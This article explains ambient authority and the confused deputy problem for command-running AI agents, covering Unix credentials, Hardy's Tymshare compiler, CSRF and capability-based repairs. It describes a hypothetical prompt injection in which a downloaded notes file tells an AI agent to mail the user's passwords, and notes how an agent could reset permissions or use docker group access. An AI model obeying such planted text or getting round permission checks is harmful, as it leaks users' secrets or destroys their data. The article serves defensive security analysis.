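# Ambient user authority and the confused deputy problem in agents that run commands

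## What it means for a program to act with a person's authority

Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a program on an ordinary computer tries to open a file, the operating system checks which user the program runs as. If that user may open the file, so may the program, whatever its purpose. The closely related confused deputy problem occurs when someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it to act for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the case of a compiler that overwrote a billing file. Ambient authority and the confused deputy problem are important for software agents, which take general requests and work out the commands themselves, because an agent runs many different commands for one person and reads a lot of text written by others.

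### One request, thirty years apart

In the early 1990s a group at the University of Washington built Rodney, a "softbot" (software robot) that pursued goals by planning and issuing Unix commands. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) gives as one of its tasks compressing, at midnight, every file larger than 10 megabytes that has not changed for more than a week. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), from the same project, works through the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". A plausible office chore combines the two kinds of task. A user tells an agent to compress every file over 10 megabytes that has not changed for a week, and to mail the list to a colleague.

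Today the user can type that sentence to a coding agent, a language model connected to tools that read and write files and run commands. The model writes one command to search by size and date, another to compress the matches, and a third to send the message. How agents arrive at their commands has changed completely since Rodney, but how those commands run has changed much less. A process hands them to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the operating system checks each action against the account that the process runs under.

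This hypothetical example shows how far the agent's authority can exceed its task. Suppose the user's home directory holds 50,000 files, all owned by the user, of which 12 meet the test, and the agent sends the list to one address. Suppose also that the agent runs without a sandbox, which is a limit set from outside a process on what it can reach.

| Step | What the task needs | What the agent holds |
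|---|---|---|
| Find the files | Names, sizes and dates of 50,000 files | Their full contents as well |
| Compress them | Reading and replacing 12 files | Reading, changing or deleting any of the 50,000 |
| Mail the list | One message to one address | Any message to any address, from the user's account |

The search reads only the size and date of each file, which reveal little. For the compression, the agent needs only 12 files but could alter the other 49,988. It can also reach beyond the home directory to shared folders that the user may write to, and to any remote machine or online service for which the user has left a key or password on the disk.

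Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) uses the card game Solitaire to show how a program can do harm without breaking any of the operating system's rules. Solitaire only needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a game. On common operating systems, though, it runs with all of its user's authority, so it could search the user's mail and sell what it found. Miller and Shapiro attribute this to a flaw in the systems' approach to access control rather than a bug in the usual sense, since each system works as its designers specified.

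It is harder to specify in advance what access an agent needs than what Solitaire needs, because the agent's needs depend on the next request. That request may involve 30 quite different files and a calendar, so the easy choice is to give the agent access to the user's whole account once and leave that access in place.

### Permission, authority and names

Miller and Shapiro define a *subject* as the finest-grained unit of computation that can have distinct rights. On some systems each running process is a subject, while on others the subject is a user account together with every process the account has started. In the second case, the user's text editor, card game and agent all count as one subject, so the system cannot give the agent fewer rights than the editor. A *resource* is what the rights apply to, such as a file, device, account or network service.

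A *permission* is a right, recorded by the system, to act on a resource directly. *Authority* is what a program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a certain system file and Bob does not, but Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. Similarly, the colleague in the office chore has no permission on the user's home directory but learns the names of 12 files in it from the message.

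Permissions also combine. Permission to read any of 50,000 files and permission to send email are each unremarkable, but an agent with both has the authority to send any of those files to anyone with an email address.

How much of that authority an agent will ever use depends on its behaviour, which can't be determined from the permission records. The records are still enough to set an outer bound, if we assume that every program does the worst its permissions allow. Miller and Shapiro call this approach safe but too pessimistic as a general method, because it ignores programs designed to restrict what others can do. For the agent itself, though, the pessimistic bound seems about right, because nobody can yet tell from examining a language model what it will do with the next document it opens.

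*Designation* is identifying a particular thing, for instance by a file name. On most systems, a name carries no right to use the thing it identifies. Rights are recorded in an *access control list*, which is kept with the resource and specifies which users may do what to it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this arrangement to a world with doors but no keys, where a door either opens or stays shut when a person walks up to it. Similarly, a Unix program's authority is ambient because the program supplies a name when it asks to open a file but chooses no credential to go with it. The main alternative is the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource and authorises its holder to use it.

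Keeping names separate from rights makes it hard to limit a program's authority. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the Unix copying command, cp. The shell passes cp two file names as plain text. To open those files, cp must be able to open any file the user might have named, so the least authority it can work with covers everything the user can reach in the file system. A compression program that receives only the names of 12 files needs the same authority, even though its task involves just those 12.

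### Least privilege

The standard rule against this is that a program should hold only the authority its task needs, a principle called *least privilege* or least authority. Saltzer and Schroeder include it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

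Saltzer and Schroeder recommend least privilege mainly to limit the damage from accidents, rather than attacks. The rule also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it shortens the inquiry when someone suspects misuse. If one of the 12 files is corrupted and only one program could have written to it, an investigator has to examine only that program, whereas the search may never end if everything the user ran that week could have written to it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the rule to the military's "need to know". They also warn against treating any of their eight principles as absolute, since a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look at the design again.

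Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the 1975 wording of the principle means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. For example, suppose a program has permission to write only one file, and that file is the startup script that the user's shell runs at each login. The program can add any command to the script, and the command will run at the next login with all the user's permissions. A count of files, like the one in the table, can therefore badly understate what a program can cause to happen.

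### Mistakes and confused deputies

Excess authority does no harm until something goes wrong. Two different failures can then cause damage that looks the same: the agent may make a mistake while working only for its user, or it may use the user's authority on behalf of someone else.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a user who tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. No attacker is involved, and the user had every right to delete those documents but would never have chosen to meet the request that way. In the compression task, an agent might read 10 megabytes as 10 kilobytes and compress 20,000 files instead of 12. In the mailing half, as Etzioni and Weld point out, a softbot that knows of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon cannot conclude that there is only one. Theirs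 looks up all the Mitchells there and, if need be, asks the user to choose. An agent that skips this check may send confidential memos to a stranger.

Authority limits how large such errors can be, though it does not cause them. An agent that can write to only 12 files cannot compress 20,000. But somebody has to choose those 12 files. If the agent chooses them based on the same misreading of the request, the grant will cover the wrong files and will not prevent the error.

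The other failure requires a second party. A *deputy* is a program that acts for others and manages authority or requests from more than one source. It becomes a *confused deputy* when someone gets it to use its authority for a party who lacks that authority. With language models, this usually happens through *prompt injection*, in which an agent takes text in the material it reads as instructions. Suppose the agent, to describe the 12 files for the colleague, opens a notes file the user once downloaded along with one of them. The notes contain an instruction for any AI agent to mail the user's saved passwords to a certain address. If the agent complies, every access check passes, because the user is allowed to read the passwords and send mail. Whoever wrote the notes then has the passwords, despite having had no access to the machine.

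*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies how the hostile request arrives as one difference from the older operating-system cases. In those cases the request was an explicit call to a program, while an agent encounters it as a passage in a document, an e-mail or a tool's output. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" because, it says, language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

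The same command can be a mistake, the act of a confused deputy, or a proper action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file with a particular number. The same instruction can be routine cleanup or destruction of data, depending on who gave it and what the user had asked for. An access control list cannot distinguish the two cases because it records users and files, which are the same in both.

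Siu and colleagues also object to definitions that count any instruction found in a document as an attack, since a user may keep a list of steps in a file and want the agent to follow it. If an agent acts on an out-of-date note that the user wrote, it has taken text as instructions, but no other party has gained the use of any authority, so the failure is a mistake and not a case of a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy even though no prompt was involved, because a user only had to give it a file name.

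The two failures call for different safeguards, a distinction Saltzer and Schroeder had already drawn. They observe that mechanisms that provide real protection are also very useful against mistakes, but that a mechanism for preventing mistakes is of little use as protection if someone can deliberately bypass it. A standing instruction to the agent never to delete anything is a modern example of the second kind. It may prevent many slips, but it offers little protection against hostile text, because the agent weighs the two against each other and may follow the hostile text.

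A limit on authority, enforced from outside the agent, helps against both. An agent limited to 12 files and one address can neither read the passwords nor send them to the thief. But hostile text could still lead it to ruin those files, or to paste the contents of a confidential one into the message it is allowed to send. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a study of limits on the authority that agents pass to one another, proves more generally that if a destination is both authorised and open to outside observation, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes can prevent a leak through it. Preventing such leaks therefore also requires inspecting the message.

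## How a Unix process inherits everything its user may do

On Unix and similar systems such as Linux, a process's authority over files depends mainly on the *user ID* of the account it runs under. A login program sets this number when a person signs in. Each process started afterwards inherits it from the process that started it, so a coding agent has its user's authority as soon as it starts.

### From login to command

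*The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes how login worked on early Unix. A process called init created one process for each terminal. When someone typed a name and the right password, the process for that terminal set its user ID to that person's and then replaced itself with the shell.

The order is much the same today. Debian's *login.c*, the source code of a current Linux login program, shows that the program starts as root, the administrator account, whose user ID is 0. After checking the password, the program loads the list of the user's groups and sets the main group. It then splits into two processes. One remains root so that it can close the session later, while the other changes its user ID to the user's and starts the shell. The program has to set the groups first because a process that has given up root can no longer choose its groups.

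To start a command, the shell first uses *fork* to make a near-copy of its own process, called a child. *Exec* then replaces the program running in the child. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the reference page on process identities, a child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs. Exec keeps these IDs unless the new program is setuid, in which case it runs with the authority of its file's owner. Ubuntu's *execve* manual page calls it "highly misleading" to describe exec as starting a new process, since only the program changes.

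Suppose the user in the running example has user ID 1000. The login program starts the shell with that ID. When the user types the name of the coding agent, the shell forks, and the child execs the agent, keeping the same ID. To search for large files, the agent forks and execs a second shell, which forks and execs the search command. The compression and mail commands inherit the user ID in the same way. The language model usually runs on a company's servers and has no user ID on this machine. It only sends back the text of the commands, which run with the authority of the local program that executes them.

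### Real, effective and saved IDs

A process carries several user IDs. The *real* user ID records who owns the process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses the *effective* user ID for permission checks. The *saved* user ID is a copy of the effective ID made when the program started, and it lets a setuid program drop its extra authority temporarily and then take it back. For file permissions, Linux uses a fourth ID, which almost always equals the effective ID. For the agent and its ordinary commands, the real, effective and saved IDs are all 1000.

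A process also gets permissions from its groups. It has a main group and can have up to 65,536 supplementary ones, which can give the agent access to other people's files, such as those in a shared project folder. Some groups confer much more authority. On a machine with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, members of the "docker" group can usually send commands to a service that runs as root. An agent in that group can use the service to gain access to the whole disk, so in practice it has root's authority even though its user ID is still 1000.

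An agent cannot easily run a command with less authority than it has itself. Howells explains in *Credentials in Linux* that a process may alter only its own credentials. Without root, it can switch its effective user ID only to one of the IDs it already has. If those are all 1000, the agent has no less privileged user ID under which to run, for example, a compression program.

### The permission check

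Each file carries the user ID of its owner, a group ID, and nine permission bits, which allow or refuse reading, writing and executing for three classes: the owner, members of the group, and everyone else. When a process asks to open a file, the kernel first walks along the path, and the process needs *search* permission on every directory on the way. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* then gives rules for the file itself that amount to this:

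1. If the effective user ID is 0, allow the request. (To execute a file, even root needs at least one of its three execute bits to be on.)
2. Otherwise, if the effective user ID equals the owner's, apply the owner's three bits and stop.
3. Otherwise, if the file's group is among the process's groups, apply the group's three bits and stop.
4. Otherwise, apply the bits for everyone else.

One of the 12 large files, /home/ana/reports/survey.csv, belongs to user 1000 and the group "research". Its permission bits are rw-r-----, so the owner may read and write it, the group may read it, and others may do neither. The agent's compression command has search permission on each directory in the path. It is not running as root, but its user ID matches the owner's, so the kernel applies the owner's bits, "rw-", and lets it read and write the file. The colleague's process runs as user 1001, who is not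 the owner but belongs to "research", so it may only read the file. A process run by any other non-root user may neither read nor write it.

The kernel applies only the first class that matches, even if a later class grants more access. If the bits were ---r-----, the colleague could read the file but its owner could not. Denying the owner access gives the user little protection from the agent, because any process with the owner's user ID can change the file's bits. An agent that is denied access can run one command to restore the permission and then try again.

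Deleting a file requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself. In Ritchie and Thompson's design, a directory entry holds only a name and a pointer to the file's description, which is stored elsewhere. Deleting a file removes the entry, and the system frees the data once no entries point to the file. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) describes write permission on a directory as permission to create and delete files there.

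This matters for compression. A program such as gzip reads survey.csv, writes a new file called survey.csv.gz, and deletes the original. It needs to read the original but never writes to it. A user who has marked survey.csv as read-only to keep it safe has protected it from editing, but the agent can still delete it. The same rule lets the agent delete a file that belongs to someone else, if it sits in a directory the user may write to. (Shared directories such as /tmp usually carry an extra bit that prevents this.)

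### A name goes in, a descriptor comes out

Ritchie and Thompson write the call that opens a file as open(name, flag). The name identifies the file, and the flag specifies whether to open it for reading, writing or both. No argument specifies which authority to use. The kernel takes that from the process's user ID and groups, which is why the authority is ambient.

The call returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that the process uses to refer to the open file. The process then reads and writes using the descriptor instead of the file's name. The kernel checks permission when the process opens the file, so a process that has a file open for reading can usually keep reading it even if the owner later withdraws permission.

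Fork also gives the child all its parent's open file descriptors, and exec leaves them open unless the program has marked them to close. The shell uses this for redirection. When a user types "<" and a file name after a command, the shell's child process opens the file as descriptor 0 and then execs the command, which reads from descriptor 0 without receiving the file's name.

A process that passes a file descriptor to another process gives it the right to use that one file. Howells notes that Linux records the opener's credentials with each open file, and that later checks on the file should use those credentials instead of the current process's, to avoid confused deputy attacks when the file passes to a more privileged process. But an ordinary command that receives a descriptor still has its user ID, so it can open by name anything else the user can.

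### Why the kernel cannot separate the wish from the act

Security writers call this scheme *discretionary* access control because it leaves the rules for a file to the discretion of whoever controls it. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), written for the US National Computer Security Center, adds to the definition that a subject with a permission can pass it on, perhaps indirectly, to any other subject. Under the alternative, *mandatory* access control, the system sets rules that individual users cannot waive.

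Discretionary access control is meant to leave access decisions to the user, but in practice the user's programs make them. In Jordan's example, Drake wants a sensitive file that only Doe may read. Drake writes a useful utility with a hidden function and persuades Doe to run it. The utility runs with Doe's identity, so it can read the file and copy its contents into another file that Drake has set up so that Doe can write to it and Drake can read it. The access rules permit every step. Jordan concludes that discretionary control works only against accidents and against honest users browsing each other's files.

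When an agent tries to open the user's password file, the kernel decides whether to allow it based on the user ID, the file name and the operation. It has no record of what the user typed to the agent or what the agent has just read.

*Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control* (Mao, Li and colleagues) argues that users' access rules are sound but systems enforce them badly, because enforcement assumes that one party is responsible for each request when several may have influenced it. The paper proposes tracking every party that could have influenced each process and file, counting the network as a party, and granting a request only if each of those parties would be allowed to make it alone.

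In the running example, this would stop the theft of the passwords. The downloaded notes would carry the network's label, the agent would acquire the label by reading them, and the kernel would then block it from reading a file that only the user may read. The kernel would also block the compression, because the network has no permission to write in the user's directories. An agent that consults a model over the internet would carry the label from its first exchange with the model. Mao and colleagues allow exceptions for particular programs, but these assume that the program handles its input correctly, which nobody can assume about a language model.

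### What else comes with the account

Files are only part of what an agent receives. The table lists other things that a typical personal account makes available without root.

| What the agent can use | How it gets it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Open file descriptors | From its parent process, at fork and exec | Using those files and connections, including ones the agent could not open itself |
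| Tokens in environment variables | From its parent, at exec | Calling the service that issued the token, as the user |
| The ssh-agent socket | Its address is in an environment variable, and it accepts the user's own processes | Logging in to remote machines that accept the user's keys |
| Stored cloud credentials | Files in the home directory | Whatever the cloud account allows, such as reading stored data or deleting servers |
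| Stored mail credentials | Files in the home directory, or the desktop's password store | Sending mail as the user, and often reading the mailbox |
| Browser cookies | Files in the browser's profile directory | Acting as the user on sites where the user is logged in |

Only the first two are inherited in the strict sense. *Environment variables* are short pieces of text, such as the name of the home directory, that one program passes to the next at exec. Debian's login program normally clears them and sets a few harmless ones. But many users set up their shell to add access tokens for online services, and every later command receives a copy unless the program that starts it leaves them out.

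The program ssh-agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps the user's private keys in memory and uses them to answer login challenges from remote machines. A coding agent that connects to it never receives the keys, but it can log in wherever they work for as long as ssh-agent holds them. Users can have ssh-agent ask for confirmation each time it uses a key, though few do.

The agent's user ID only lets it open the file where a credential or cookie is stored. The remote service then checks the token from that file and cannot tell which program sent it. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), lists both cookies and user IDs as examples of ambient authority, since a browser attaches cookies to its requests automatically. Unlike a user ID, a stolen token or cookie may also work from any other computer until it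 expires or the user cancels it.

Moving secrets from files into a program's memory gives them only limited protection. Under the classic Unix rules, one process can attach to another with the same user ID, as a debugger does, and read its memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page describes an optional restriction on this and gives the example of a compromised chat program that extracts credentials from the user's browser and remote sessions. At the restriction's first level, a process can normally attach only to its own descendants. This would stop the agent from reading a running browser's memory, but the agent could still read the browser's cookie file.

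### When a program chooses the commands

This design made sense in its original setting. Ritchie admits that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind", and says that he and his colleagues had not had to deal with malicious users. The permission bits protected users from one another. Users didn't need protection from their own copy command, because it copied the files they had just named and then stopped. They exercised judgement when they typed each command, so checking only the user's identity was enough.

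Programs had hidden functions and bugs even then, as Jordan's example shows, so the assumption was never entirely safe. But a hostile program had to contain its harmful action in advance. A coding agent composes its commands as it goes, partly from text that strangers wrote, and it may run dozens for one sentence the user types. Instead of writing a utility, Drake might only need to put a paragraph in a file that Doe's agent is likely to read.

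Early Unix could limit which commands an account could start by launching a chess game or a text editor at login instead of the shell. The user could then do only what that program offered. Ritchie and Thompson report, though, that users of the editor needed a way to leave it temporarily to run the formatting program and other utilities. Limiting an agent's commands raises a similar difficulty, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from being able to run whatever command the next request needs.

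Investigating a mishap also becomes harder. Ritchie took comfort that the user responsible for a disaster was generally easy to identify afterward. If files go missing from Ana's account today, the ownership records and most system logs will show user 1000, whether Ana or the agent deleted them.

### Giving the agent its own account

An administrator can use existing Unix mechanisms to separate the agent from Ana by creating a second account, say with user ID 1002, and running the agent under it. The kernel then treats the agent as a different user, so the agent cannot open Ana's private files or attach to or stop Ana's programs, and the ssh-agent refuses its connections. If the new session starts with a clean environment and no inherited descriptors, the agent does not inherit Ana's tokens either. Logs and file ownership also distinguish the agent from Ana. The visitorbot, a software agent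 of the 1990s, already had its own account.

For the search step, this arrangement can fit the task closely. Reading a file's size and date requires search permission on the directories above it but no permission on the file itself. Ana could let user 1002 list and search her directories without letting it read any of the 50,000 files. She would first have to check the files' own permission bits, because many systems by default create files that everyone may read, and a closed home directory may be all that protects them. Opening that directory to the agent would expose every such file inside.

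Compression is more awkward because the agent replaces the 12 files, so it needs write permission on their directories as well as permission to read the files. If they are in three directories that hold 400 files in total, the agent can delete any of the 400 or replace it with a different file of the same name, although it needs to replace only 12. The compressed copies will belong to user 1002, so Ana may be unable to edit or even read them. Linux's extended access control lists help because they can set permissions for individual accounts, and a directory can hold default entries for new files. Without such defaults, according to the Arch Linux manual, a new file's permissions depend on the permissions the creating program specifies and on its permission mask.

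The agent could mail the list from its own address, but the colleague would then receive it from an unfamiliar sender. If Ana instead copies her mail password into the agent's account, the agent can again send anything to anyone in her name. User IDs do not prevent this, because the mail server never receives them. A separate account also does not, by itself, keep the agent off the network. Linux firewalls can filter outgoing connections by user ID, but somebody has to write and maintain the rules.

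The MIT CSAIL notes call separate user IDs a cumbersome way to confine a program, mainly because only root can create them and file permissions across the whole system may need changing. That seems too harsh for a long-running agent on a machine whose owner is also its administrator, since the owner sets up the account only once and doing so keeps the most valuable credentials out of the agent's reach. The criticism is fair if the aim is to match authority to each task, because the account keeps whatever permissions Ana has granted it. The agent that compressed 12 files on Monday can still delete the other 388 on Tuesday unless she remembers to withdraw the permission.

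## The confused deputy: Hardy's compiler step by step

Giving a program its own account limits its authority, but other people can still use that authority for their own purposes. Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, had only one permission its users lacked, which was to write in one extra directory. A user still destroyed a company's billing records through it, and every access check passed.

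In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls this a "nearly true story" in which he changed inessential details. He published it in 1988 and dates the events to about eleven years earlier, around 1977. The events took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy already knew of capabilities and thought them neat and tidy, but this incident convinced him they were necessary.

### How Tymshare lost its billing file

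Tymshare's operating system protected files in much the same way as Unix. A directory called SYSX held a compiler, (SYSX)FORT, which translated users' programs into a form the computer could run. The incident went as follows:

1. Users started the compiler by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT, which gave it the use of their own permissions. They could add the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so its staff added code that recorded them in (SYSX)STAT. The compiler contained that file name as a fixed piece of text.
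3. To let the compiler write STAT, the staff marked the compiler's file with a "home files license". A program with this mark could write files in its home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.
4. The same directory contained (SYSX)BILL, the billing information.
5. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The operating system found the home files license and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

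Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm. Someone who typed the name out of curiosity would have destroyed the same data.

It is also hard to say which code was at fault. The debugging code opened the file the user asked for, as it should, and was correct when written. Hardy says it became wrong, without anyone changing it, when the staff added the home files license. To foresee this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then, he adds, it is not clear what they should have done.

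### Checking the name

If the compiler checked file names before opening files, it would have to allow names outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere, for instance to a directory that a project shares. Hardy objects to a narrower check that refuses only names in SYSX, because that name did not exist when the programmer wrote the debugging code. Someone with legitimate access to SYSX, such as a staff member who maintains the compiler, might also reasonably want the output there.

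The narrowest check would refuse only (SYSX)BILL. But the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added.

All these checks rely on the spelling of a file name, which does not show whether this particular user may write the file. An accountant who maintains the bills and a customer could both type "(SYSX)BILL", but only the accountant should be allowed to write that file.

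### Changing the operating system

The staff could instead change the operating system's rule for whether a program may open a file. Suppose, in simplified form, that the rule starts as "the user may write the file". With the home files license it becomes "the user may write the file, *or* the program has a home files license *and* the file is in its home directory". The new clause lets the compiler write its statistics, but it also lets the compiler write debugging output in SYSX, because the clause applies to everything the program does.

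Hardy reports that every clause they added to permit a category of access created security problems in previously secure programs, and every restriction broke other, legitimate programs. The last time he wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Tymshare then added an operating system call that let programs choose between their two authorities, which Hardy describes as switching hats. The compiler could select the user's authority before opening the debugging file, so that an attempt to open BILL would fail, and select the home files license before opening STAT. This repairs the compiler, but some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had ways of granting authority over things other than files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were spread around the system. The call also protects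 only programs whose authors remember to use it.

Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. A list could protect BILL by excluding the compiler, which never needs that file. STAT is harder to protect because the compiler must write to it while running for users who are not allowed to. If the list on STAT includes the compiler, a user can name STAT as the debugging file and wipe out the statistics. If the list names users instead, excluding ordinary users prevents the compiler from recording their statistics, while including them lets them overwrite the file without the compiler's help. Requiring both the compiler and the user to be on the list leads to the same two outcomes.

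Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues more generally that access control lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the information needed for the decision is lost as a request passes from one party to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system received a file name from the compiler with no record of who had chosen it.

### Two masters

Hardy traces all of this to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user gave it authority by running it, and Tymshare gave it authority through the license. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters". Its programmers meant it to use the user's authority for debugging output and the license for statistics, but a request to open a file had no way to specify which authority to use. The operating system therefore allowed the write if either authority was enough. A program with a single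 source of authority can be in a similar position if it takes requests from parties who do not share that authority.

The word "confused" can mislead. Mark Miller, co-author of *Paradigm Regained*, remarks in a discussion among capability researchers started by Karp (2026), *Confused deputy*, that the attack has nothing to do with confusing the deputy. The compiler correctly interpreted the file name it received, opened that file and wrote its output there.

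### The capability repair

Hardy also notes that Tymshare needed two separate arrangements for each file, one to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorise it to do so, whereas a capability does both.

In Hardy's repair, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file from the start. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler writes its statistics through the first capability and its debugging output through the second. It needs no file names, and the operating system does not look up anyone's permissions.

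The user may still know the name "(SYSX)BILL" but has no capability to that file, so cannot pass one to the compiler. STAT is also safe, because the compiler uses its capability to that file only where its own code refers to it, and the user's choice of output file cannot change that. Hardy considers it essential to the repair that the compiler not only have authority over STAT but also explicitly designate that authority when using it.

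Redirection in a Unix shell has a similar effect, because the shell opens the file with the user's permissions. If the user had redirected output to BILL, the shell would have failed to open the file and would not have started the compiler.

A programmer can still recreate the problem in a capability system. In Karp's discussion, William Leslie points out that a deputy could keep its capabilities in a table and let its clients choose one.

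Hardy adds that capability-based systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was by then a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability system called KeyKOS, so this claim deserves less weight than his analysis of the compiler, which readers can check for themselves.

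### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the problem in terms of a user U, a deputy D and a privilege p, which is the right to perform a particular operation on a particular resource. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

1. U does not have p.
2. D has p.
3. U sends D a request.
4. D exercises p as a consequence of that request.

At Tymshare, U is the user, D is the compiler and p is the right to write to BILL. The compiler had this right and the user did not. The compiler wrote its debugging output to BILL because the user asked it to.

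Permission records can show only whether the first two conditions hold, since the other two concern who asked for an action and what caused it. Mark Miller observes in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019) that most formal models of access control cannot express the confused deputy.

But the definition is too broad. Suppose p is instead the right to write to STAT. The user lacks p, the compiler has it, the user asks for a compilation, and the compiler records statistics as a result. All four conditions hold, even though Tymshare wanted the compiler to do this.

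Gallo therefore refines the definition. A deputy is confused when it applies its authority to a target that the request designates, for an action that the requester was not entitled to cause. The user's request does not designate STAT, so recording the statistics no longer counts as confusion. "Entitled to cause" allows for services that do things people cannot do directly. For example, a customer cannot move money between banks but is entitled to cause a payment, so a payment service that makes the transfer is not confused. Someone still has to decide what each requester is entitled to cause. Gallo also leaves open how a system would distinguish an action that a request caused from one that the deputy started on its own.

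Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, compare outcomes instead. Under their definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every resource an attacker might want to change, either the attacker's actions make no difference to the resource's final contents or the attacker could have written those contents directly. The compiler fails this test because different source programs lead to different contents in the billing file, and the attacker could not have written any of those contents directly.

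In Rajani and colleagues' version of the story, the compiler also records what each user owes in the billing file. A user can legitimately change the bill by submitting a longer program, but the test would count this as an attack. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers mark parts of a program as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy deliberately acts on someone else's influence there, and exempt those parts from the test.

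The two approaches differ on whether it is a confused deputy attack when an attacker controls what a deputy writes but not where. Rajani and colleagues say it is, giving the example of a web server that passes hostile text to a protected database. Gallo's refined definition seems to exclude this case, because the request does not designate the target. So does Karp's short definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else." The choice of definition affects how much one can expect from capabilities. In Rajani and colleagues' model, capabilities stop attackers from supplying a forbidden target but not from influencing what a deputy writes to a target it already holds.

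### The same problem in a web browser

In *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), the deputy is a web browser. When a user logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. In *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, a standard for cookies, Barth (2011) warns that some browsers also attach cookies to requests started by other parties' pages, even if those parties do not know what the cookies contain.

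Suppose Ana is logged in to her webmail and opens a hostile page in the same browser. The page contains a form filled in to make the webmail site forward all her mail to the attacker, and a script submits the form as soon as the page loads. The browser sends the request with Ana's cookie, and the webmail server turns on the forwarding unless the site or the browser has some further defence. According to an explanation quoted in Schneier's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, the server verifies that the request came from an authorised user's browser, but not that the user authorised it.

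| Part of the definition | Tymshare | Forged web request |
|---|---|---|
| U, who lacks the privilege | The user running the compiler | The author of the hostile page |
| D, which has it | The compiler | Ana's browser |
| p, the privilege | Writing the billing file | Changing Ana's mail settings |
| How U designates the target | A file name | A web address |
| What supplies the authority | The home files license | Ana's cookie |

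Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser with the compiler. The browser works for both its user and the sites whose pages it displays, and a request doesn't show which of them wanted it. CSRF is still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks it third, up from fourth the year before, although the list counts no CSRF flaws among the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

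Some of the defences have the same problem as the repairs at Tymshare. A site can mark a cookie "SameSite=Strict", which tells the browser to withhold it from requests that another site starts. IETF's *Cookies* (2026), a draft update of the standard, calls this a robust defence against CSRF but describes legitimate uses that it breaks. If Ana follows a link from her webmail to a private project page on another site, the browser withholds her cookie for that site. The site reports that the page does not exist, although she is allowed to see it.

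A looser setting, "Lax", sends the cookie when a user follows an ordinary link. Some login procedures fail under Lax, so the draft includes an even looser mode as a temporary measure. It also has a special rule for the browser's refresh button. The exceptions are accumulating much as they did in Hardy's rule for opening files.

Another defence, closer to a capability, is for the site to put an unguessable secret in each of its own forms and reject any submission that lacks it. The attacker can still create a form that submits to the site but cannot fill in the secret. Waterken describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority.

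However, the secret does not stop *clickjacking*, in which a hostile page loads the site's genuine page in an invisible frame and gets the user to click on it, for instance by displaying a game underneath. The form in the frame is genuine, so it contains the secret. The browser used the cookie to fetch that form, so the site still relies on ambient authority one step earlier. Waterken therefore proposes putting a secret in the address of any page with sensitive buttons, so that an attacker cannot load the page at all. Barth suggests a similar use of web addresses as capabilities, but cautions that it does not solve everything. One problem is that anyone who obtains such an address can use it.

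### Trojan horses

Drake's file-stealing utility in Jordan's example was a *Trojan horse*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as a program that appears useful but has a hidden and potentially malicious function. Hardy calls Trojan horses the "companion problem" of the confused deputy.

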